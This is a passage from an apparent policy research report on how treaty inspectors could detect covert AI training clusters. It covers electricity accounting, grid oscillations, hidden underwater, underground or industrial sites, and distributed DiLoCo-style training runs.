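| Billed use | −2,650 |
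| Street lights and the utility's own buildings | −50 |
| Technical losses, estimated at 12% of supply | −420 |
| Unexplained remainder | 380 |

The remainder averages 43 MW, slightly more than the 40 MW that a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw. But theft, broken meters and estimated bills, which are common on poor countries' grids, could equally explain it. An error alone of two percentage points in the estimate of technical losses would change the remainder by 8 MW.

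Inspectors can learn more from changes in the remainder than from the size of the remainder, provided the accounts are monthly. The 40 MW cluster would add only 2.7% to Norvia's annual supply if it ran for 100 days, but about 10% in each month it ran. Inspectors would need several years of earlier accounts to know how much the remainder normally varies.

The next table assumes that the monthly variation is a tenth of the total loss rate and that inspectors investigate a rise of twice that variation. If the variation is random, this rule produces a false alarm about once every four years. A load exactly at the limit would trigger an investigation in only about half the months. The loss rates are real but approximate, and Haiti's dates from the mid-2010s.

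| Total losses | Country with about that rate | Smallest load that stands out, as a share of average demand | On Norvia's 400 MW grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | United States | 1% | 4 MW |
| 18% | Pakistan | 3.6% | 14 MW |
| 23% | Kenya | 4.6% | 18 MW |
| 60% | Haiti | 12% | 48 MW |

On Haiti's own, much smaller grid, the limit would be roughly 12 MW. Honest monthly accounts could therefore expose the 40 MW cluster there, which the comparison with national demand could not rule out. Kenya's limit would be about 84 MW, so the accounts could expose the 200 MW cluster but not the 40 MW one. Pakistan's limit would be around 800 MW, so even the largest cluster would be indistinguishable from ordinary theft and billing errors.

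Inspectors can find smaller loads by repeating the subtraction on individual feeders, the lines that carry electricity from a substation to a few streets or factories. If a feeder in Norvia carries 5 MW on average and losses are 23%, the same rule gives a limit of 0.23 MW, below the 0.4 MW draw of a 10^24 FLOP cluster. The true limit would be higher, because theft varies more from month to month on one feeder than across a country. Norvia would have about 80 such feeders, and many utilities in poor countries do not meter theirs reliably.

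The method cannot detect a cluster that pays its electricity bills. To find one, inspectors would need a list of large customers, what each one does and, if possible, their hourly meter readings.

### A flat load with fast swings

A training cluster runs day and night, so its hourly load is high and nearly flat. Homes use the most electricity in the evening, offices use more during the working week, and most factories slow down between shifts. Only the part of a cluster's load used for cooling varies with the weather. The cluster's load would also rise sharply when the training run started and fall when it ended.

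Hourly readings could rule out most of the five factories and cold stores on Norvia's list as hidden training clusters. They would be less useful for the six data centers and four cryptocurrency mines, which run around the clock as a training cluster does. Smelters, water pumps and desalination plants can also have flat loads.

Faster measurements might separate AI training from these other loads. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly compute in unison, then pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Ordinary cloud computing consists of millions of small, unsynchronised jobs, so its total load changes over minutes or hours. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI*, put training swings at tens of megawatts,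 repeating every 1 to 20 seconds. They expect smaller swings when a data center runs finished models, because fewer servers work in unison.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that each H100's power draw swings by 667 watts between full power and idle, when the chip draws about 100 watts. The estimate includes an allowance for losses in the power supply. If every chip's draw changed at the same time, the total would swing by 19 MW for 29,000 H100s and by 0.2 MW for 290.

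Measurements from real sites are scarce. The most useful come from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's dense group of data centers. In July 2025 its engineers saw power on one line swing by 10–15 MW after another line went out of service, which at first looked like grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, compared recordings from four substations and traced the swings to a 100 MW data center. Its load had been cycling about every 2.5 seconds since before the outage, which only concentrated the swings on one line.

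The engineers then examined about a year of recordings. The data center's load had cycled every 1.4 seconds in the first summer and every 5 seconds for much of the time afterwards, so an inspector could not search for one fixed rhythm. Mishra and colleagues do not establish that the site was training AI models. They also knew the site's location from the start and had recorders at its substation. Further away, the swings were divided among so many lines that the nearest power plant showed no relevant response.

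Other recorded oscillations had nothing to do with training. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a single-author preprint review, describes a much faster one, at 14.7 cycles a second, that lasted about two hours and came from a data center's backup-power equipment. It also finds that almost all simulation studies of these effects use load profiles that are invented or derived from computer activity logs. Heavy industry is another source of confusion. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared the load profiles of AI data centers with those of steel mills.

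### Has anyone detected training from outside?

No published study appears to have found an unknown training cluster from grid measurements. The closest, *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), simulates three AI data centers of 200–250 MW each on a standard test grid and tests a method for finding moments when their loads move together. The method needs only one reading per second, which many control rooms already collect.

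The detector caught 5 of 13 synchronised episodes. It flagged 52% of the time windows that contained an episode and 20.8% of those that did not. Because windows without an episode were far more common, only about 28% of the flagged windows contained one. The test was also easier than a real inspection, because Chaudhary and colleagues labelled the test data using the same correlations the detector used. They also specified in advance which three substations to monitor, which inspectors would have to work out for themselves.

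Sensors far from a data center can detect very large events. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a Virginia power line caused many data centers to switch to backup power at once. Cheerla puts the lost load at about 3,800 MW. Ting Labs, which sells grid monitoring, says its 1.4 million household sensors recorded the effects across the eastern half of the United States. The lost load was about 19 times that of the largest cluster considered here, and explaining the event required no search.

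A smaller grid would respond more strongly to the same swing, because it has fewer generators to absorb it. Grid frequency rises slightly when load falls, and it does so almost identically at every socket in the country. A rough estimate of the effect is:

frequency ripple = power ripple × 50 ÷ (2 × H × S × 2π × swings per second)

S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. The table assumes that S is 500 MW, H is 4 seconds and the swing repeats every 2.5 seconds, and it leaves out any correction of the frequency by the generators. It uses the 249 watts per chip that *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives for the main component of the swing.

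| Cluster | Power ripple | Frequency ripple in Norvia |
|---|---|---|
| 290 H100s | 0.07 MW | 0.0004 Hz |
| 2,900 H100s | 0.7 MW | 0.004 Hz |
| 29,000 H100s | 7.2 MW | 0.04 Hz |

Good instruments can resolve about a thousandth of a hertz, so the two larger clusters might be detectable. American researchers have built a sensor that plugs into a wall outlet, according to Electronics360's *Compact device gauges grid stability* (2026). An embassy could presumably run one without asking its host. The sensor would show only that something on the grid was pulsing, and inspectors would still need substation recorders to find the source. This use is speculative, since nobody seems to have tried it.

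An operator could also remove the swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that did so on a cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia chips. Whenever a chip would otherwise pause, the software gives it meaningless calculations to keep its power draw up. This eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. Operators can turn the feature on with a single setting.

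Honest operators also have reason to smooth their load. According to Cheerla, the American utility Southern Company limits slow swings at a large site to 10 MW. As such rules spread, a smooth load will become normal for AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that observers can reliably classify what chips are doing from power readings when a state is trying to deceive them. A pulsing load is therefore worth investigating, but a steady one is no evidence against training.

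How a site responds to power cuts and voltage dips could provide another clue. Data centers often switch to batteries when the voltage dips, and those that start their generators may stay off the grid for 20–30 minutes. A supposed warehouse that dropped off the grid after every lightning strike would be worth inspecting. But *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that measurements at the grid connection cannot always distinguish a switch to backup power from a fall in computing work. Crypto mines also drop off the grid, and they account for 28 of the 32 large events of this kind that the Texas grid operator has analysed since 2023.

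### What hidden crypto mines show

Cryptocurrency miners use specialised computers to compete for payment by solving numerical puzzles. They hide their operations where mining is illegal or electricity is easy to steal. Cases of hidden mining are the closest thing to a test of whether authorities can find concealed computing from its electricity use.

| Country | Reported scale | Time in operation | What persisted |
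|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | About 100 houses in one district | Raids came nearly two years after a 2023 ban | District's electricity use fell 55% after the raids |
| Malaysia | 13,827 premises | Found between 2020 and August 2025 | Still active in late 2025 |
| Iran | 1,400 to 2,400 MW | Six years after licensing began in 2019 | Over 95% of machines unlicensed in 2025 |
| China | Perhaps 2–3 GW after the 2021 ban | Still active four years later | About 14% of world bitcoin mining in October 2025 |

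Kuwait's electricity ministry noticed abnormal consumption in Al-Wafrah, where some houses used up to 20 times the normal amount. If a normal house there averages 5 kW, four houses using 20 times as much would match the 0.4 MW cluster. The large fall in consumption after raids on the cryptocurrency mines confirmed the ministry's suspicion, but by then the mines had become a big part of a small district's load.

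Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, estimated that it lost 4.6 billion ringgit to cryptocurrency miners who stole electricity. At an assumed 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is about 10 TWh, or an average of a little over 200 MW for more than five years. The largest cluster would draw about as much power, yet this load was under 1% of Malaysia's demand. To find the theft, the utility metered the electricity entering local transformers and compared it with customers' bills. Inspectors would make the same comparison on a feeder. The utility found thousands of mines this way and through raids, but the theft continued.

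Iran shows how uncertain a government can be about how much of its grid's power goes to illegal cryptocurrency mining. In 2025 one official estimate put the load at 1,400 MW. Officials also attributed a 2,400 MW fall in demand to miners going offline when the government cut internet access during the June war with Israel. Offices and factories were closing at the time, so the 2,400 MW figure may be too high. The state pays informants to report mines, which suggests its meters are not enough to find them.

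Chinese authorities relied heavily on internet traffic to find cryptocurrency miners. In late 2021, regulators in Jiangsu province traced mining to about 4,500 internet addresses, roughly a fifth of them at state-owned organisations. The machines used 260,000 kWh a day, or about 11 MW on average. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded China's share of global bitcoin mining falling to zero in July 2021 and returning to 22% by September. The Centre locates miners by their internet addresses, which can be disguised, so some miners probably kept operating through the summer while hiding their location.

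Few of these reports give how long a mine operated before it was discovered. The years in the table measure how long mining as a whole continued, and individual mines may have lasted only weeks. We also don't know how many mines the authorities missed, so we can't calculate a probability of detection from these cases.

A training cluster is easier to detect than a cryptocurrency mine in some ways and harder in others. Mining computers work independently, so an owner can put 15 kW of them in each of a thousand houses, whereas conventional training needs fast links between chips, which concentrates the load. Miners also lose little by switching off during an inspection, while a training run with a deadline loses time. But a mine has to stay in contact with the outside world to get paid, and a cluster can train without an internet connection. Miners also tend to steal electricity because it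 is their largest expense, which gives the utility a reason to look for them. A state-run cluster would have less reason to steal, because its electricity bill would be small compared with the cost of its chips.

The most important difference is that the government itself might be protecting the cluster inspectors are looking for. In all four countries, the government wanted to find the mines and could read the meters, send police and cut off the supply. If governments with full access missed hundreds of megawatts for years, inspectors with partial access should expect to do worse against many small loads.

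### Power stations behind the fence

A cluster with its own power station would not appear in the grid's records. Wasil and colleagues mention a simpler version, a data center inside an existing power plant. The data center could draw electricity before the meter that records what the plant sends out, and the operator could report that electricity as the plant's own use. A hydroelectric station normally uses about 1% of the electricity it generates, so inspectors should question one that reports using 10%.

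Inspectors can calculate how much fuel or water private generation needs. The figures below assume 0.26 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, 35% efficiency for gas turbines and 90% efficiency for a water turbine.

| Average load | Diesel a day | 30,000-litre tankers | Natural gas a day | Water through a 100 m drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 MW | 2,500 litres | One every 12 days | 2,600 m³ | 0.45 m³ a second |
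| 4 MW | 25,000 litres | Five every 6 days | 26,000 m³ | 4.5 m³ a second |
| 40 MW | 250,000 litres | 8 a day | 260,000 m³ | 45 m³ a second |
| 200 MW | 1.25 million litres | 42 a day | 1.3 million m³ | 230 m³ a second |

Diesel is a poor choice for the largest cluster, because 42 tankers a day would be conspicuous and the fuel would show up in a small country's import figures. Gas is easier to conceal if the site is next to a gas field, since the fuel doesn't have to pass through customs or a public pipeline. But inspectors could compare the field's output with what the country exports, flares and burns in known plants. Turbines at this efficiency also release nearly twice as much energy in heat as in electricity, much of it in exhaust at several hundred degrees, which a thermal satellite could detect more easily than a warm roof.

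Turbines may need air-pollution permits, but a government could waive them for its own project. The turbine makers' delivery and service records would be a better source.

A hidden cluster running on hydropower would more likely draw on an existing dam than a new one, which would be easy to spot. Dams burn no fuel, so inspectors would have no fuel records to check. They could instead estimate the dam's output from rainfall, river gauges and satellite measurements of the reservoir's level, then compare it with the reported figure. But a 10% error in the estimated flow could hide 40 MW at a 400 MW dam.

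The 0.4 MW cluster could run on one diesel generator like those hotels and hospitals keep for power cuts. In countries where the grid fails every day, many businesses run them for hours at a time, so a fuel delivery every 12 days would give nobody a reason to look inside the building.

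## Sites built to be hidden: underground, underwater or inside other industry

Some owners may prepare for inspections by putting the cluster on the seabed, in a mine or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Researchers disagree about whether this could work for a large cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) states that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden because they use too much power and cover too much ground. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Clusters of that size could complete between 3.4 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

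Neither claim comes from a test. Rahman's claim is a premise in a paper about training spread over many small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealment has been studied too little. The evidence on hidden sites consists almost entirely of engineering estimates.

### On the seabed

Underwater data centers are the most carefully studied of these sites, although they are probably the least likely hiding place. They are sealed steel capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to shore by a cable for power and data. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers 36 metres down off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drawing 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander runs capsules of about 400 servers each off Hainan.

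Teague and colleagues asked whether capsules like these could house a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. If each capsule drew 2 MW, which is more than any independently verified capsule has drawn, the cluster would need 75 to 100 of them on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Neither power nor cooling would stop the project, because submarine cables already carry gigawatts and Natick used only 3% of its power for cooling.

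The main obstacle to an underwater cluster is maintenance. Technicians on a large training run constantly reseat connectors, clean fibre ends and replace failed links. Nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule, so the owner has to raise it or work around the fault. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Natick, Microsoft's underwater data centre, failed. That was about an eighth of the rate on land, and Microsoft credited the nitrogen inside and the absence of people. But a cleaner atmosphere does not reduce faults in the optical links. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's record with Llama 3 implies one every half hour on 100,000 H100s. A restart clears many of them, but the broken parts accumulate. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could get through a run by installing many spare chips and links, though this would take a great deal of extra money and time.

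They compared the ways an inspector might find such a site:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellites | A warm patch on shallow, calm water | Currents dilute the heat on most open coasts |
| Underwater microphones | Transformer hum, within about 5–20 km | Ships, pumps and wind farms hum at the same pitch |
| Underwater drones with sonar | The capsules themselves | The host can detect them and would have to consent |
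| Optical and radar satellites | Cable ships, crane barges and shipyard output | A working capsule is invisible to them |

The thermal result follows from one division:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues estimate that 150 MW would warm a lake with almost no current by 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top ten metres mix. On most open coasts the warming would be smaller than the natural variation in sea temperature, which is 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in steady waters. Laos and Paraguay, where electricity figures could not rule out a hidden cluster, have no coast, so an underwater site there would have to be in a river, lake or reservoir. Inspectors would be most likely to notice the heat in still water.

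Listening works slightly better than thermal imaging at sea. Microphones can listen for the hum of transformers, which is at twice the frequency of the power supply, or 100 to 120 cycles a second depending on the country. The American network that tracked submarines relied on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, but existing underwater data centers sit in shallow water, where sound fades much sooner. Inspectors would therefore usually need microphones inside the host's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from shore. The loudness estimate could be off by 15 decibels either way, so the detection range is rough. An agreement could grant the right to place microphones and run sonar surveys, and a state that refused would attract suspicion.

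Building and servicing an underwater site would be much easier to detect than running it. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes much the same skill as building large capsules. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transmitter. Repairs would bring vessels back to the same place throughout the training run.

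A low-capability state would almost certainly need foreign shipyards, ships and crews to build an underwater site. Inspectors could then track a few dozen ships instead of watching every coastline, unless a sponsor with its own fleet disguised the work as an ordinary cable project.

### In a mine or a cavern

Teague and colleagues consider underground sites easier to run because technicians can walk in. They do not calculate what signs of such a site would be detectable, but rough figures are easy to work out. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area for 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 2,000 m². The figures in the table are based on halls 8 metres high and broken rock that takes up 50% more space than solid rock. A less compact layout could produce several times as much broken rock.

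| Cluster | Average load | Broken rock | Area of a heap 5 m deep | Air needed, if it warms by 15 °C | Water needed, if it warms by 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 H100s | 0.4 MW | 700 m³ | 140 m² | 22 m³ a second | 0.01 m³ a second |
| 2,900 H100s | 4 MW | 7,000 m³ | 1,400 m² | 220 m³ a second | 0.1 m³ a second |
| 29,000 H100s | 40 MW | 70,000 m³ | 14,000 m² | 2,200 m³ a second | 1 m³ a second |
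| 146,000 H100s | 200 MW | 350,000 m³ | 70,000 m² | 11,000 m³ a second | 5 m³ a second |

The heap of rock dug out for the 40 MW cluster would cover about 140 Sentinel-2 pixels, and moving it would take some 7,000 lorry loads. The heap would be hard to miss beside a new tunnel in empty country. A working mine already produces such heaps, so inspectors would have to compare the amount of waste rock with the amount of ore the mine sells. Housing the cluster in a disused mine might require hardly any digging.

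Heat is a better clue because it travels only about three metres into rock in 100 days, so nearly all of it has to be carried to the surface in air or water. The fans of a large mine move hundreds of cubic metres of air a second, and the 40 MW cluster would need several times that, so it would more likely use water. Inspectors could look for warm water entering a river, or for cooling towers with no factory beside them. The 4 MW cluster could share the ventilation of a working mine. Deep mines give off warm air anyway, so a thermal image of the shaft would be weak evidence of a cluster that small.

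An underground site needs as much electricity as one on the surface, and its power line or fuel deliveries remain above ground. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a secret supply on that scale may be possible. A low-capability state would have to get such a reactor from a foreign navy.

Geophysical sensing can detect underground cavities. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use it to look for underground construction, but that it may not distinguish a data center from other digging. Seismic sensors can record blasting, and repeated radar images can show ground that has sunk by a few centimetres. Gravity instruments can detect missing rock. An empty hall for 29,000 H100s, 100 metres down, would weaken gravity directly above it by about 80 parts in a billion, and a good field instrument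 can resolve changes of roughly 10 parts in a billion. However, the instrument has to be almost directly above the hall, and old mine workings produce the same effect. Gravity surveys could therefore help inspectors check a mine they already suspect, but are impractical for searching a whole country.

### Inside a factory or a known data center

According to Teague and colleagues, an ordinary industrial building is the easiest hidden site to set up. Equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, nobody wonders why people work there, and the owner may need to build almost nothing. They add that, once finished, such a site may be easier to detect than one on the seabed.

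A hidden cluster's cooling may look out of place on its building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW cluster fits in about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers would look odd on a building that small. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and a cluster of 100 would fit in a 12-metre container.

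A large factory with its own cooling towers would show no such mismatch, but inspectors can compare its electricity use with its output. Over 100 days the 40 MW cluster would use 96 million kWh. Cement takes about 100 kWh a tonne, so a cement works claiming to have used this electricity would have to account for nearly a million extra tonnes, perhaps half of what a country the size of the fictional Norvia uses in a year. It would also have to show the limestone, kiln fuel and customers for that cement. Aluminium takes about 14,000 kWh a tonne, so a smelter would have to account for only 6,900 tonnes. That is a tenth of what a plant making 250,000 tonnes a year produces in 100 days, and a bad month could explain the discrepancy. Smelters are therefore harder to check, and inspectors would need their hourly meter readings and records of raw materials.

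Ordinary data centers need a different check, because their product is computing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that undeclared chips at a known site could sit among the declared servers, in areas that supposedly hold none or in secret rooms, and that staff could move them during an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for secret rooms by checking the building against its design documents, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the site's actual power draw with what the declared chips should use. This becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers, as a telephone company's data center probably would.

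### How large a site could stay hidden

The dispute is partly about what counts as "frontier". The largest sites of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, and at that size Rahman is surely right about low-capability states, most of which could not supply the power at all. Many small countries also lack the electricity for the 200 MW cluster, so disguising it there would not help. Egypt and Pakistan could supply it unnoticed, so inspectors there would depend on detecting the construction work, the heat or the purchase of 146,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not think inspectors could rule it out with full confidence.

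Koopmanschap and Barten make the stronger case at 40 MW. A large smelter, or a mine with its own river water, could plausibly host such a cluster without an obvious change in satellite images. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers, which Rahman cites, can miss obscure sites even when nobody is hiding them. At 4 MW and below, a cluster may pass for an ordinary building without any special effort to hide it.

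The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is also thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, one of the few with published results for automated data center detection. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The owners were not hiding these sites, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a disguised one.

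Chip records set a looser limit that does not depend on finding buildings. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for nearly seven of the 200 MW clusters if all were H100s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the proposal, reports a more optimistic estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving about 300,000, or enough for two such clusters. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

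Hidden sites are further limited by what a state can build itself. Many poor countries have miners who could dig a cavern and builders who could refit a factory, but few make large transformers, turbines or industrial chillers. A 40 MW site would therefore probably require orders that show up in foreign suppliers' records, while local electricians could install a 4 MW site with equipment bought for a hospital or a cold store. Suppliers' records help detect a site built by a state acting alone, but help much less when a sponsor brings its own engineers and equipment.

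### Sites finished before monitoring began

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that gigawatt-scale data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers for around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A hidden site would be smaller and quicker to build, but construction would still be its most visible phase. Treaty talks can easily last two years, so a government could start building when they open and finish before the agreement takes effect and gives anyone the right to ask questions. Inspectors who then order new images will have missed the construction.

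Inspectors can use old satellite images to recover some of what they missed. Sentinel-2's free archive begins in 2015, and Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, so the archive covers the period when anything built specially to house these chips went up. Inspectors could list every large roof, spoil heap and power-line clearing that has appeared since 2020 and ask the government what each one is for.

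The archive is much less useful for detecting a converted old factory or mine. The visible changes might be a few chillers and a larger transformer, which are too small for Sentinel-2 to show. Higher-resolution commercial satellites could show them, but these mostly photograph what customers order, and a remote industrial town may have only a few usable images from the whole period.

Teague and colleagues see the same limit at sea, where a cable laid before monitoring began, or one that passed for a commercial project, would have left no distinctive trace. Stored ship positions may help a little, because inspectors could check where each of the 20 to 30 power-cable ships has worked since 2020 and try to match every stop to a known cable or wind farm. This would reveal only the stops that match neither, and a sponsor's ship that had switched off its transmitter would be missing from the records.

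Governments with spy satellites probably hold better pictures of places where a cluster could be hidden than any company sells, and the parties to an agreement could ask them to search their files. Negotiators could also order detailed images of mines, smelters and large factories when talks begin, to give inspectors a baseline for later comparison.

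## Training spread across many small sites

A developer can train a model on groups of chips at separate sites that exchange updates over the internet every few minutes or hours. Researchers call this low-communication training. A sponsor could in principle replace one 4 MW building with hundreds of rooms, each too small to need registering. Satellites and electricity meters would miss nearly all of them, but the sponsor would still have to get the chips, and would need more of them than a single site would require.

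### Why developers normally keep the chips together

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. At each training step, chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, which is the set of changes to the weights that would help the model predict that text better. In a large run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. They average their gradients after every step to keep the copies identical, and only then start the next step.

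The copies therefore exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights, and do so tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits a second (Mbps), would take about 235,000 updates of eight days each, or some 5,000 years. Data centers avoid the problem with short, fast links, typically of 400 gigabits a second (Gbps) or more.

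The other problem is that every copy of the model must wait for the slowest one to send its results, so one faulty chip can stall thousands of others (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). In a single building, technicians can at least reach the faulty chip quickly.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023. It lets the copies drift apart for a while before bringing them back together. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the cycle:

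1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_old, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends with weights θ_m.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends the difference.
4. A program averages the differences from all M sites.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result.

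In symbols:

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts that average, which gives 0.92. The usual one adds momentum, so the weight moves further if earlier rounds pushed it the same way:

v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

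θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

Here v is a running total of past changes and η sets the size of the outer step. Momentum gives much better models than plain averaging. The reasons are partly unclear, because Δ is not strictly the gradient of any function, and the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

The table shows the reduction in communication for a model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each. A full exchange is 200 GB, which takes about 160 seconds at 10 Gbps. The table assumes 100,000 steps of 10 seconds each and counts only the time to send.

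| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent by each site | 20,000 TB | 200 TB |
| Time computing | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| Time sending | 185 days | 1.9 days |
| Share of time spent computing | 6% | 86% |

At 100 Mbps, closer to an ordinary internet connection, each exchange would still take about four and a half hours. Later methods therefore also shrink what the sites send. One of them, SparseLoCo, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, compared with 32 bits for each of the 4,096 weights in a full exchange:

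compression = (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The site stores the changes it left out and adds most of them to the next round. This method would shrink the 200 GB in the example to 2.7 GB.

Other versions reduce the time sites spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights in pieces while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo has a central program merge whatever updates have arrived, so a site that fails or falls behind doesn't delay the others.

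The newest work tries to limit the loss of quality from merging many copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as a tradeoff for the method's savings. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, has each site exchange fewer numbers with more of the other sites, which reduced the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

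### What researchers have trained this way

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, DiLoCo's loss for the largest model was 0.1% lower than ordinary training's. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion weights, and DiLoCo beat ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication.

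The method therefore works better with larger models and worse with more copies. Making up even a 1% difference in loss takes a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Nobody has tested close to 10,000 copies, but if each further eightfold increase had the same effect, that many would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to reach the same quality.

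Douillard and colleagues used Decoupled DiLoCo to match ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights, with the chips split into eight groups. In a simulation of the breakdowns that 1.2 million chips would suffer, the method kept the equipment doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2–5 Gbps. However, Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that Acker and colleagues' version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

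Google's sites were professional data centers. The most relevant test for inspectors is Covenant-72B, a model that independent participants trained over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The table compares it with other runs. The table's training compute figures are estimates from the standard formula of 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

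| Run | Weights | Training compute | Separate groups of chips | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 | Internet |
| Google's longest Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 | Data center network |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 | Internet |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 | Internet |

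Each Covenant site trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so it was computing about 94.5% of the time. The finished model came close to Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on two tests of common sense. The comparison is only rough because the two models were trained on different text. The Covenant model is still a large advance on earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on the same exam, and a checkpoint of a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

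Covenant-72B is weaker evidence for a secret run than it first appears, partly because its connections may have been considerably faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues give speeds of at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Their compression settings imply that each update was about 2 GB, which would take 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps, twice the reported time for the whole exchange.

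The second is that every site would have had to register under MIRI's draft treaty. Each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which is above the treaty's limit of 16.

Pluralis-8B used much smaller contributors, mostly people with consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting the model among the participants so that nobody needed enough memory for a full copy. The run took 40 days and was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s. It used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

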